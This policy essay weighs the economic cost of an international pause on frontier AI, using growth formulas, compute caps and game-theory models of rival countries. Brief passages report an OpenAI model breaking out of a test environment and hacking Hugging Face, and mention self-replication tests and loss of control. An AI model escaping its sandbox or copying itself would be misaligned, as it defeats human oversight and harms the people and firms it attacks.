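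People disagree about how much a six-month lead is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes a critic's warning that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". But Sweet (2026), in *Who’ll win AI race?*, reports Furman's view that being first will probably matter only in some areas, while all countries share the danger of AI systems going rogue. A country that gets a better model for designing batteries six months late can still build the batteries, but one that falls six months behind in finding flaws in military software might not be able to recover.

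*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a government acting in its own interest would give up the chance to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) first if the expected harm from losing control of it were greater than the expected benefit of getting there first. The other side would not have to pay or promise anything, but each government would have to believe in the danger.

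When one country rises in rank, others fall, so changes in rank cancel out in a global total. But a change in American rank matters to an American president who has to sign the treaty, so it belongs in the pause cost of the United States.

### What supporters of a halt concede

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their November 2025 draft treaty has several drawbacks that would not appear in a GDP forecast, in addition to the lost capabilities, the cost to industry and markets, and the loss of the American lead.

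The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Most of the estimates above are for a year or two, but losing half a percentage point of annual growth would matter far more over twenty years.

Governments would also have to ban some research, which Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the ban narrow and think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research. Inspectors would interview researchers and, at first, have continuous physical access to large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers but think uncontrolled AI development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

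Companies could keep running existing models, but could not give them more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training, a tenth of the limit for new models. Some of the gains that Furman expects from existing models might depend on retraining them for particular jobs, so this version of a pause could cost more than one that did not limit retraining.

Scher and colleagues do not estimate what a pause would cost. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, so the exact cost hardly matters to them, though it matters more to governments that think the danger is smaller.

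### Why there is no single figure

EIA could estimate the cost of Kyoto, at 4.2% of GDP in its strictest case, because the treaty set a target in tonnes for particular years and EIA had a forecast of emissions without the treaty. Other economists disagreed with the estimate, but they knew what EIA was estimating. An AI pause has no agreed length or limit, and economists could use either Acemoglu's forecast of the economy without one or Wachter and Wachter's.

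Ordinary economic statistics don't help much in estimating the cost of a pause. *AI oversight is difficult*, an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI, describes a proposal for "AI satellite accounts", which would supplement a country's main economic accounts by tracking things like spending on compute. The proposal's supporters worry that a finance ministry that relies on conventional data will underestimate the chance that AI reduces its revenue from taxes on work. They also want companies to share data on how they divide their compute between training models and running them. A pause would stop much of the training but leave most of the running unaffected, so estimating its cost requires this data, which only the companies have for now.

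## Will a pause become more expensive as AI improves?

The third premise of the argument about delay is that a pause becomes more expensive as AI becomes more valuable. Testing it requires only evidence of whether the cost is rising or falling, not an exact figure for the cost today. But the premise should refer to the value of the improvements forgone in a pause, not AI's total value. Existing models stay in use during a pause, so AI's total value could rise for years without making those improvements any more valuable.

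A pause gets more expensive over time only if each year's improvements to AI are worth more than the last year's. Suppose AI is worth $300 billion to a country this year and would be worth $600 billion next year and $900 billion the year after. Each year's improvements add $300 billion, so a one-year pause costs that much whether it starts this year or next, even though AI doubles in value in between. If AI would instead be worth $1,200 billion in the third year, a pause starting this year still costs $300 billion, but one starting next year costs $600 billion.

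### A formula for the loss

Guthmann (2026) asked in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* how much benefit the world would lose per unit of time, and had not seen a great analysis of the question. A simple formula at least shows what the answer depends on.

Let *a* be the number of percentage points that new capabilities would add to economic growth each year. After one year of a pause, the economy is *a*% smaller than it would have been. After two years the gap is 2*a*%, and after three it is 3*a*%. The gap averages half of *a* during the first year, 1.5 times *a* during the second and 2.5 times *a* during the third, which adds up to 4.5 times *a*. For a pause of *T* years:

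loss during the pause ≈ *aT*² ÷ 2, as a percentage of one year's output

The table applies this to a three-year pause. The values of *a* are illustrations, and all the losses are percentages of one year's output.

| *a* | Gap when the pause ends | Loss during the pause | Further loss if the economy catches up steadily over three years | Further loss over 20 years if it never catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
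| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 12% |
| 2 | 6% | 9% | 9% | 120% |
| 10 | 30% | 45% | 45% | 600% |

American output is around $34 trillion a year, so a loss of 9% would be about $3 trillion. Compounding would make the figures in the bottom row somewhat higher. Because the formula squares *T*, a pause twice as long costs four times as much while it lasts.

The formula assumes that firms benefit from a new model as soon as it exists, but they rarely do. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors needed decades to get the full benefit, because they had to rearrange buildings designed around a single rotating shaft. If firms take two years to put a new model to use, cancelling next year's models has no effect on output for the first two years of a pause. When *a* is 2, this delay reduces the loss during a three-year pause from 9% to 1%.

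Most of the missing loss comes after the pause ends. The gap keeps widening for two more years while firms wait for models that developers would otherwise have finished long before. Firms may also get faster at adopting AI. If they needed only six months to adopt a model, the loss during the same pause would be about 6%, so the visible cost of a pause can rise even if models improve no faster than before.

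### Catching up afterwards

If researchers kept having ideas and chip makers kept improving their chips during a pause, developers could train much better models soon after it ended. Within a few years, the economy might then mostly catch up to where it would have been without the pause. If it didn't catch up at all, most of the loss would come after the pause.

History offers few good examples of such a recovery. The closest may be the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947 and which rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to its old trend. AI developers might find it harder to catch up after a pause. Aircraft makers paid for the jet engines, but AI developers are among the chip makers' most important customers, so a pause would probably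 slow chip development too.

Governments might also keep some restrictions in place after a pause ends, as in the Bayesian Investor model. In that model, AI businesses lose about $1.8 trillion in revenue during the two-year pause and $63 trillion over the following six years. Those amounts depend on the investor's extreme growth forecast, but they show how much the rules after a pause can matter.

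A quick recovery also brings back the danger sooner. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo warns that countries would keep accumulating compute during a slowdown and, if their agreement collapsed, could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much. Fast catch-up is therefore a benefit only if researchers have made AI safer in the meantime.

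### The case from growth models

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argues that a pause will become harder for its supporters to defend over time. They often say that they favour technology and growth and want an exception only for AI. Barnett replies that simple growth models predict at least a tenfold rise in economic growth once AI can substitute for human labour. AI would then be responsible for nearly all new technology and nearly all improvement in living standards, so stopping it would stop almost all progress. He compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880.

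The models give this result because machines can be built faster than a population can grow. A country that needs more workers normally has to wait for children to grow up. If machines can do all the work, the country can spend some of its output on more machines, then use the extra output to build still more. If growth rose from 2% to 20%, *a* would be 18, and a three-year pause would cost at least 81% of a year's output.

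Barnett's comparison with electricity works better for a long pause than for a short one. Thomas Edison didn't open his first power station in New York until 1882. A three-year halt starting in 1880 would have done people at the time very little harm, while a thirty-year halt would have made their children much poorer. The pause in this comparison would also have let people keep using the generators and lamps they already had.

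The timing of the gains also matters. If machines that can do all human work would otherwise arrive in 2035, a three-year pause starting in either 2027 or 2032 would delay them until 2038, unless researchers caught up. The loss would be about the same, but it would begin eight years after a decision made in 2027 and three years after one made in 2032. Most governments would find the later pause much harder to accept.

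### Is AI improving faster?

Barnett's argument is about AI that doesn't exist yet. Measurements of recent progress are a better guide to the next few years, and the most detailed come from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let METR's staff see internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

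METR's staff tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress to AI helping with the research. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If AI speeds up its own development, each year of a pause would prevent more progress than the year before.

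The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. However, METR does not seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

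In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests a rival explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit OpenAI got earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many AI benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around then, companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. nostalgebraist points out that this jump came from OpenAI's models alone and that Anthropic's models made a similar one in late 2025.

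A one-off improvement in training would raise the cost of a pause once, after which it could stay level, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the cost will keep rising. Both explanations could be right, since METR's staff think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 and AI matters more now. They saw data from inside the company that nostalgebraist did not, which is a good reason to give their view more weight.

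However, economic growth doesn't necessarily speed up as much as progress on benchmarks does. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and a model that improves twice as fast at these tasks may not improve twice as fast at helping a manager settle a dispute between two departments.

### More money at stake

Revenue is a rough measure of what AI is worth to its customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. At those rates, a company that started 2024 with $1 billion in revenue would have added about $2 billion in 2024 and $12 billion in 2025.

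The acceleration in revenue growth is weaker evidence than it looks that each year's improvements are worth more than the last, because revenue also grows when more customers start using an existing model, which a pause would allow. Part of the acceleration also comes from combining two companies. Todd finds that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total.

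Investment is growing too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion. Data centres would stay useful during a pause, so growing investment adds less to the country's costs than to the number of people who would fight a pause.

Stock market listings could further increase the number of people who would find a pause expensive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was citing a potential market of $30 trillion, close to the annual output of the United States. The figure is a sales pitch, but investors who believe it will think a pause very expensive.

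The Bayesian Investor model shows how this could increase opposition to a pause. In the model, a pause makes the S&P 500 fall by 22.5% if AI is one important technology among several, and by 31.8% if AI is the main source of economic growth. The investor expects losses on this scale to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken a pause, though voters worried about their jobs would oppose weakening it.

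AI companies might not oppose every kind of limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development, and Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because of the benefits it would give up. Executives with that view could support slower development and still lobby hard against a pause.

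### Gains that firms have not yet taken

As Furman argued, most firms have yet to get large gains from existing models. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes businesses that had tried generative AI without yet seeing tangible benefits. Such a firm loses very little if next year's model never appears. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at today's level, it would change the world about as much as the internet did, over 20 years.

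These unused gains may also grow. If developers release a better model every few months and firms need years to reorganise around each one, a country that pauses later will have more left to gain from the models it already has, so a short pause would become cheaper over time. This effect would be weaker if better models were also easier to adopt. A small firm that can't afford to tidy up its records for today's AI might benefit at once from a model that could use them as they are.

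Robots are another possible source of growth during a pause. Bayesian Investor expects robotics to advance almost as fast as it would without a pause, because existing AI has nearly enough general intelligence and most of the remaining work is ordinary engineering. A pause would also free some chips and engineers for robotics. But developers train robots partly in simulations, which need a lot of compute, so a treaty that restricted chips could slow robotics too.

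### Will the gains from better models shrink?

The pace of improvement could also fall. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together still use less than half of the world's AI compute. They have expanded faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers make new chips, which could slow the improvement in their models.

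Even if models continue to improve quickly, economic growth might not speed up. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Each may have kept growth from slowing as the benefits of older inventions ran out, and AI could do the same. Without better models, growth might slip to 1.5%, so a pause would still have a cost. But *a* would stay at around half a point instead of rising, and a three-year pause would then cost about 2% of a year's output whenever it began.

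But the gains may be larger near full automation. In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compares a simulated economy that uses AI only as a tool with one in which AI agents can replace human workers. When agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce by 2045, the economy with agents grows at least 25 percentage points faster than the one with tools. When they make up a smaller share, the advantage is much smaller. If the real economy behaved this way, the gains from AI could look modest for years and then rise steeply, so a low pause cost in the past would be a poor guide to the future cost.

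Falling share prices are weaker evidence that a pause is becoming cheaper. If AI shares fall because investors expect less from future models, as may have happened in the July 2026 sell-off, the expected cost of a pause falls too. But shares could also fall because competition forces AI companies to cut prices. Customers then gain what shareholders lose, and a pause costs the country as much as before.

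### What a compute cap would leave untouched

The cost of a pause also depends on what it stops. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train most of the versions of its AI model Claude that it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research.

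A limit on compute prevents less progress if most progress comes from better algorithms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap training at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of Kaplan's figure. They cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers under the cap would need a little over four years to match a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today. If the compute needed fell ninefold each year, they would need about two years.

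Developers might not be able to keep up that trend under a cap. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup>. A cap would therefore slow progress more than measurements on the largest models suggest, making the cap both more effective and more expensive.

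A cap may cost little because it does little to slow AI. Suppose new capabilities would add 2 percentage points to annual growth, and developers could still achieve 1.5 of those points under the cap. A three-year pause would then cost about 2% of a year's output instead of 9%. But AI would still make three-quarters of the economic progress it would have made without the pause, and perhaps much of the progress in hacking computers or deceiving people.

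Regulators already face a version of this problem. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could miss capable models. He said relying on it had left one serious incident outside the scope of regulation, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Since June, Anthropic has suggested a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would trigger oversight but not a ban.

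*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute, because a group with a modest number of unmonitored chips might be able to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models and that the largest may have needed more compute. He guesses that matching one of the largest would still take about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even with the newest methods.

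Governments could close the gap by restricting research on algorithms, as the draft treaty does, or by limiting capability directly. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit on loss would cover improvements in algorithms that a compute cap misses, but not the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Governments give up more of AI's economic benefits as they close such gaps more completely.

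The cost of a pause strict enough to stop most AI progress has probably risen since 2024 and will probably keep rising for the next year or two, because models are improving faster and firms are likely to get better at using them. The rise is probably much smaller than the growth in revenue and investment suggests, because much of that growth comes from wider use of models that a pause would leave in place.

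### Could governments make a pause cheaper?

Governments helped make solar power cheap by subsidising it before it was competitive. They could try something similar for a pause by paying for better substitutes for frontier AI, for safety research that would let the pause end sooner, or for cheaper ways to check compliance.

The obvious substitutes are narrow AI systems, such as those that predict protein shapes. But in Sytsma's model, AI tools add only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. An economy with autonomous agents grows an average of 3.8 points a year faster than one with tools, or 2.6 in the median simulation. If the average gap applied from the start, a country that allowed only tools for three years would lose about 17% of a year's output.

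That result depends partly on how Sytsma built the model. The number of people limits growth in the economy with tools, while the economy with agents can make as many AI workers as it can afford. The model also assumes that the agents are safe, which supporters of a pause doubt. Sytsma presents the two economies as extremes, and a real pause would fall between them because existing models can already do some work on their own. Still, narrow systems seem unlikely to provide most of the benefits a country would hope to get from frontier AI.

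Safety research looks more promising because it could shorten the pause, and in the formula the loss grows with the square of the pause's length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)* models a pause in which developers learn how to prevent a catastrophe. If they move their research compute into safety work, they learn 2.16 times as fast as usual, and the first month of the pause reduces the danger about twice as much as it otherwise would. A pause half as long might then achieve roughly the same safety. With *a* at 2, cutting a pause from three years to eighteen months would reduce the loss during the pause from 9% to about 2%.

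This saving conflicts with another one. Developers could reduce the economic loss by using their idle research chips to serve customers, but in the same model they would then learn only half as fast as usual. The pause with the lowest monthly cost could be expensive overall because it would have to last longer.

Nobody knows how long safety research would take, even with generous funding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to teach researchers a lot. Kokotajlo thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. If *a* is 2, a two-year pause would cost 4% of a year's output and a ten-year pause would cost 100%. Disagreement about how long a pause must last can therefore matter as much as disagreement about economic growth.

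Cheaper verification would save much less. Kokotajlo's team estimates that checking compliance might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If countries spent $1 trillion a year on data centres, that would be $1–10 billion a year, far less than the trillions in the earlier illustrations. Better verification could still save money indirectly, because governments could leave more chips in use if inspectors could reliably tell whether they were training a new model or running an old one. Each country would also have less reason to fear that its rival was secretly pulling ahead.

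Safety research is the closest of these to solar power, because one country's spending can help every other country. But a government that paid for solar panels could see the price fall, while researchers have no agreed measure of how much safer AI has become. A solar farm also sells the same electricity as a coal plant, whereas a narrow AI system that reads X-rays can't do the other jobs a hospital might want from a general model. A system that could do them all might be as dangerous as the general model.

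Spending on substitutes for frontier AI could make a pause more expensive, because a better training method for a medical AI system might also improve frontier models. Solar power doesn't have this problem, since cheaper panels don't make coal more useful. Even a perfect substitute would only reduce the cost of a pause to zero, whereas cheap solar power can save a utility money whether or not the utility cares about the climate. A country with perfect substitutes would still have no reason to pause unless it believed frontier AI was dangerous.

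## Is a pause easier to agree early or late?

A pause will probably cost more in a few years than it would now, but governments may also fear AI more by then. Supporters of a pause disagree about whether the cost or the fear will grow faster. Some want governments to stop development as soon as possible, while others would wait until AI is close to human level.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily redirect it but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

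One of Collingridge's examples is the motor car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Its members could hardly have written good rules on exhaust fumes or traffic jams. Decades later people knew about both problems, but millions lived in places they could reach only by car.

AI doesn't fit the dilemma exactly. Researchers warned about losing control of advanced AI long before anyone could build it, though people still dispute the danger. There might also be no late stage. A city can add bus lanes after fifty years of traffic jams, but if AI permanently escaped human control, nobody could regulate it afterwards.

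Collingridge advised keeping mistakes easy to correct, for example by avoiding huge investments that tie a country to one technology. For AI, that would mean preparing early to stop, even if the right moment to stop comes later.

### Rising costs and rising fear

In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised, a pseudonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for a conditional pause, which would start only when tests showed that a model was becoming dangerous. One possible test is whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. The researcher expected this kind of pause to win more support than an immediate one, because most people agree that companies shouldn't build something very dangerous, and because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. Clearer evidence of danger would also make governments willing to pause for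 longer.

A reader replied that the cost of pausing might "shoot up" too. The reader thought that scaling up a future AI system fivefold could automate another 1–7% of a country's economy, so each month of delay would cost an economy the size of America's about $28 billion to $200 billion. The researcher agreed that cost mattered but still expected clearer danger to matter more, because governments respond more to risk than to lost income, as the Covid-19 lockdowns showed. The researcher worried more that governments would come to see powerful AI as essential to national security.

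The reader also pointed out that governments act on what they believe about costs and dangers, which may be wrong. The outcome therefore depends on a ratio:

ratio = perceived cost of a pause ÷ perceived value of the danger it would remove

A government that weighs only the cost of a pause and the value of the danger it removes accepts the pause when the ratio of cost to value is below 1. Suppose it thinks a one-year pause would cost $300 billion, and that removing the danger would be worth $100 billion. Suppose also that the cost then grows by 50% a year.

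| Year | Cost of a pause | Value of danger removed, if it doubles each year | Ratio | Value of danger removed, if it grows 30% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300bn | $100bn | 3.0 | $100bn | 3.0 |
| 2 | $450bn | $200bn | 2.3 | $130bn | 3.5 |
| 3 | $675bn | $400bn | 1.7 | $169bn | 4.0 |
| 4 | $1,013bn | $800bn | 1.3 | $220bn | 4.6 |
| 5 | $1,519bn | $1,600bn | 0.9 | $286bn | 5.3 |

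If fear doubles each year, the government accepts a pause in the fifth year, even though the cost of pausing has risen fivefold. If fear grows by only 30% a year, the government gets further from accepting a pause each year.

A pause costs least in the first year, but in both cases the government refuses it then. Low cost justifies acting early only if governments are already worried enough to accept, and Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the United States nor China was. A government must also believe that the pause would remove the danger. A president who is terrified of AI but sure that China would cheat will see little value in a treaty.

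### The case for pausing soon

Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, argued in mid-2026 for pausing as soon as possible. She doubts that governments could stop AI at exactly the right moment, because they would need time to arrange a pause and models would keep improving in the meantime. She also expects one pause to make another easier, because countries would already have systems in place for it, and voters who dislike AI but think nobody can stop it would have seen a pause happen.

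Some of her readers, also citing Covid-19, doubted that practice always helps. Scientists learned a lot from the pandemic, but many voters came to resent the restrictions and might resist them next time. Another reader replied that pausing AI research would disrupt far fewer people's lives than a lockdown did. Covid-19 is evidence that frightened governments will accept enormous disruption, and that public support can fade while the disruption continues.

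Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, argued in July 2026 that a pause at human-level AI would be harder to agree on than a pause now. Companies would have much more money at stake and would lobby harder. AI good enough to speed up safety research could also speed up research on more capable AI, probably by more, because capability is easier to measure. Research that once took a team of experts might take one person with a good model, and inspectors would struggle to find that person.

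Dickens also doubts that a leading company would stop voluntarily at the last minute. Stopping would certainly reduce its profits, but continuing might not lead to disaster, so its executives would have every incentive to convince themselves that disaster was unlikely.

He accepts one important counterargument, that AI may take people's jobs. Voters already dislike AI, and mass unemployment could turn them against it strongly enough to outweigh the money at stake. Job losses would increase both support for a pause and opposition to it, though. If a company replaces 1,000 office workers with AI, those workers have a new reason to support a pause and the company has a new reason to oppose it. A government could also compensate the workers and let development continue. Anger about jobs would therefore be less reliable support for a pause than fear of losing control of AI, because compensation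 can't relieve that fear.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that a later pause might do more good. Researchers could study the systems they were worried about and use them as assistants. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading companies keep their lead over competitors until safety work matters most, then use it to pause and do that work. A single leading company could do this without a treaty, but only until a competitor caught up.

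The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate the best time. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch superintelligence immediately or never, launching would raise life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone, *x*, was above about 97%:

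(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Waiting is a third option. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, their chance of dying each year is 2.5%. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. The chance of a good outcome would rise from 80% to 85%, a relative gain of about 6%. That is more than 2.5%, so the wait would be worth the deaths during it. If another year would only cut the risk from 5% to 4%, the gain would be about 1%, and waiting would lose more life than it saved.

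Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a human-level system to work on. He expects progress to be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, then to slow as researchers run out of easier ideas. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

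This result depends heavily on counting only people alive now. If future generations count too, human extinction is a far greater loss and a much longer wait can be worthwhile. Bostrom told a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered. Not everyone alive now would welcome his conclusion either. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent and, at 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

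Bostrom mainly asks when a pause would be most useful, but he also thinks a badly timed one could make later agreement harder. If governments paused too early and it seemed to achieve nothing, people might conclude that pausing was pointless. One critic replied that this could have happened with a pause in 2023 but was unlikely in 2026, when models were much more capable.

In another online exchange, one participant thought that governments have only a limited willingness to pause, and that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help solve the problems the pause was meant to address. The other answered that a first pause could make later ones more likely. This participant also feared that AI would get good at mathematics and persuasion long before it got good at philosophy or long-term strategy, so it might still be little help with those problems during a late pause.

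### Plan A

*AI 2040*, known as Plan A, combines an early agreement with a late pause. Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published the detailed scenario in July 2026 and stressed that it was a recommendation to governments, not a prediction. The economist Gan (2026) summarises the dates in *Agreements Have a Clock*: the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

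Even after the slowdown in this scenario, the economy would grow faster than in any boom in history. According to 80,000 Hours, annual growth reaches about 85% by 2032–33, and governments then cap it at one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and a "citizens' dividend" supports everyone else.

This could make the pause of 2035 politically easier than its true cost suggests. The two countries might be giving up an enormous amount by not building superintelligence, but voters would probably compare their lives with the year before, and they would be getting richer very quickly. Inspectors would also have had six years of practice.

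Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, gives three reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the slowdown can't last indefinitely. Treaties tend to break down. Each country might also have hidden about 1.5% of its chips, which could be enough to build a dangerous system after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, training that now takes a data centre the size of a city might eventually need only a university's computers, which inspectors couldn't track. This last problem also affects when countries can sign, because governments that wait until dangerous AI runs on cheap hardware may be unable to verify a treaty, however much they spend.

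Plan A is also designed to keep progress reversible, much as Collingridge advised. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the data centres its rival had built since signing, either with kill switches or by attacking sites deliberately placed in third countries. Both sides would then return to roughly where they started, instead of racing faster with far more compute.

Politics is the weakest part of Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the six authors recommend the plan despite a gridlocked Congress and tension with China, because they think it right to say what would be good even if nobody listens. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a government that truly believed in superintelligence might take over the AI companies instead of negotiating. Kokotajlo's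 team gives something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance.

China might be easier to persuade than the United States. Alexander points out that China is behind, so a deal that guarantees a tie would improve its position, while the United States would have to give up its lead.

### When pausing serves each country

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a way to calculate how bad losing control of AI must look before two rival countries would both pause. In its model, each country either races or pauses. Pausing means putting safety first for a while, so a country that pauses can still build superintelligence first, though a rival that races is more likely to. A racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be terrible for both countries.

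A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth less, or nothing in the harshest version. Loss of control is worth −*C* to each country, so *C* = 2 means it is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

Suppose the rivals are equally capable and a safe loss is worth nothing. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises to about 82% in one version of the model, but it also takes on the 15% risk. At *C* = 1.6, racing is worth:

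0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.6) ≈ 0.5

The country is then indifferent between racing and pausing. If *C* is higher, it prefers to pause, provided its rival does too. Using the same formulas for other cases gives these minimum values of *C*:

| Country | Will pause if its rival pauses | Will pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, safe loss worth 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, safe loss worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
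| Leader with a 73% chance of winning, safe loss worth 0 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Its rival, with a 27% chance of winning | 2.8 | 13.4 |

When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, two equally matched countries will both pause if each trusts the other to pause, and will both race otherwise. Below 1.6, they will both race even if they have promised to pause. A joint pause is harder when one country is ahead, because the country behind has less to lose by racing and won't pause until *C* reaches 2.8.

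*C* is the cost of losing control divided by the value of winning safely, so it works much like the inverse of the cost-to-fear ratio. Suppose each government thinks that losing control would cost it $200 trillion and that winning safely would be worth $100 trillion. *C* is then 2, and equal rivals could agree to pause. If AI later looks twice as valuable but no more dangerous, *C* falls to 1 and the agreement is no longer in their interest. The more valuable winning looks, the more governments must fear losing control before they would agree to pause.

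The model covers a single decision by two countries, so it can't show how their choices would change over time. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of experts whose answers vary widely. A government that cared more about the next election than national survival might not behave as the model assumes.

### How long a pause can last

Gan looks at what happens after two countries start a pause, and mainly asks how long both would keep finding the agreement worthwhile. Each country must accept the agreement in his model too, but he doesn't model the politics that leads them to negotiate.

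Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader when both stop work on more capable AI. They continue safety research, and their compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. After two years of pausing, it would need less than six months because it would have much more compute. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and respond.

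Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. A cheat who gets caught in time ends up in the race and receives 1.0. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*)

Inspectors therefore need only about a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. But as the available time shrinks, they have to inspect more intensively to maintain that chance, and both countries have to pay for the extra inspection.

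| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

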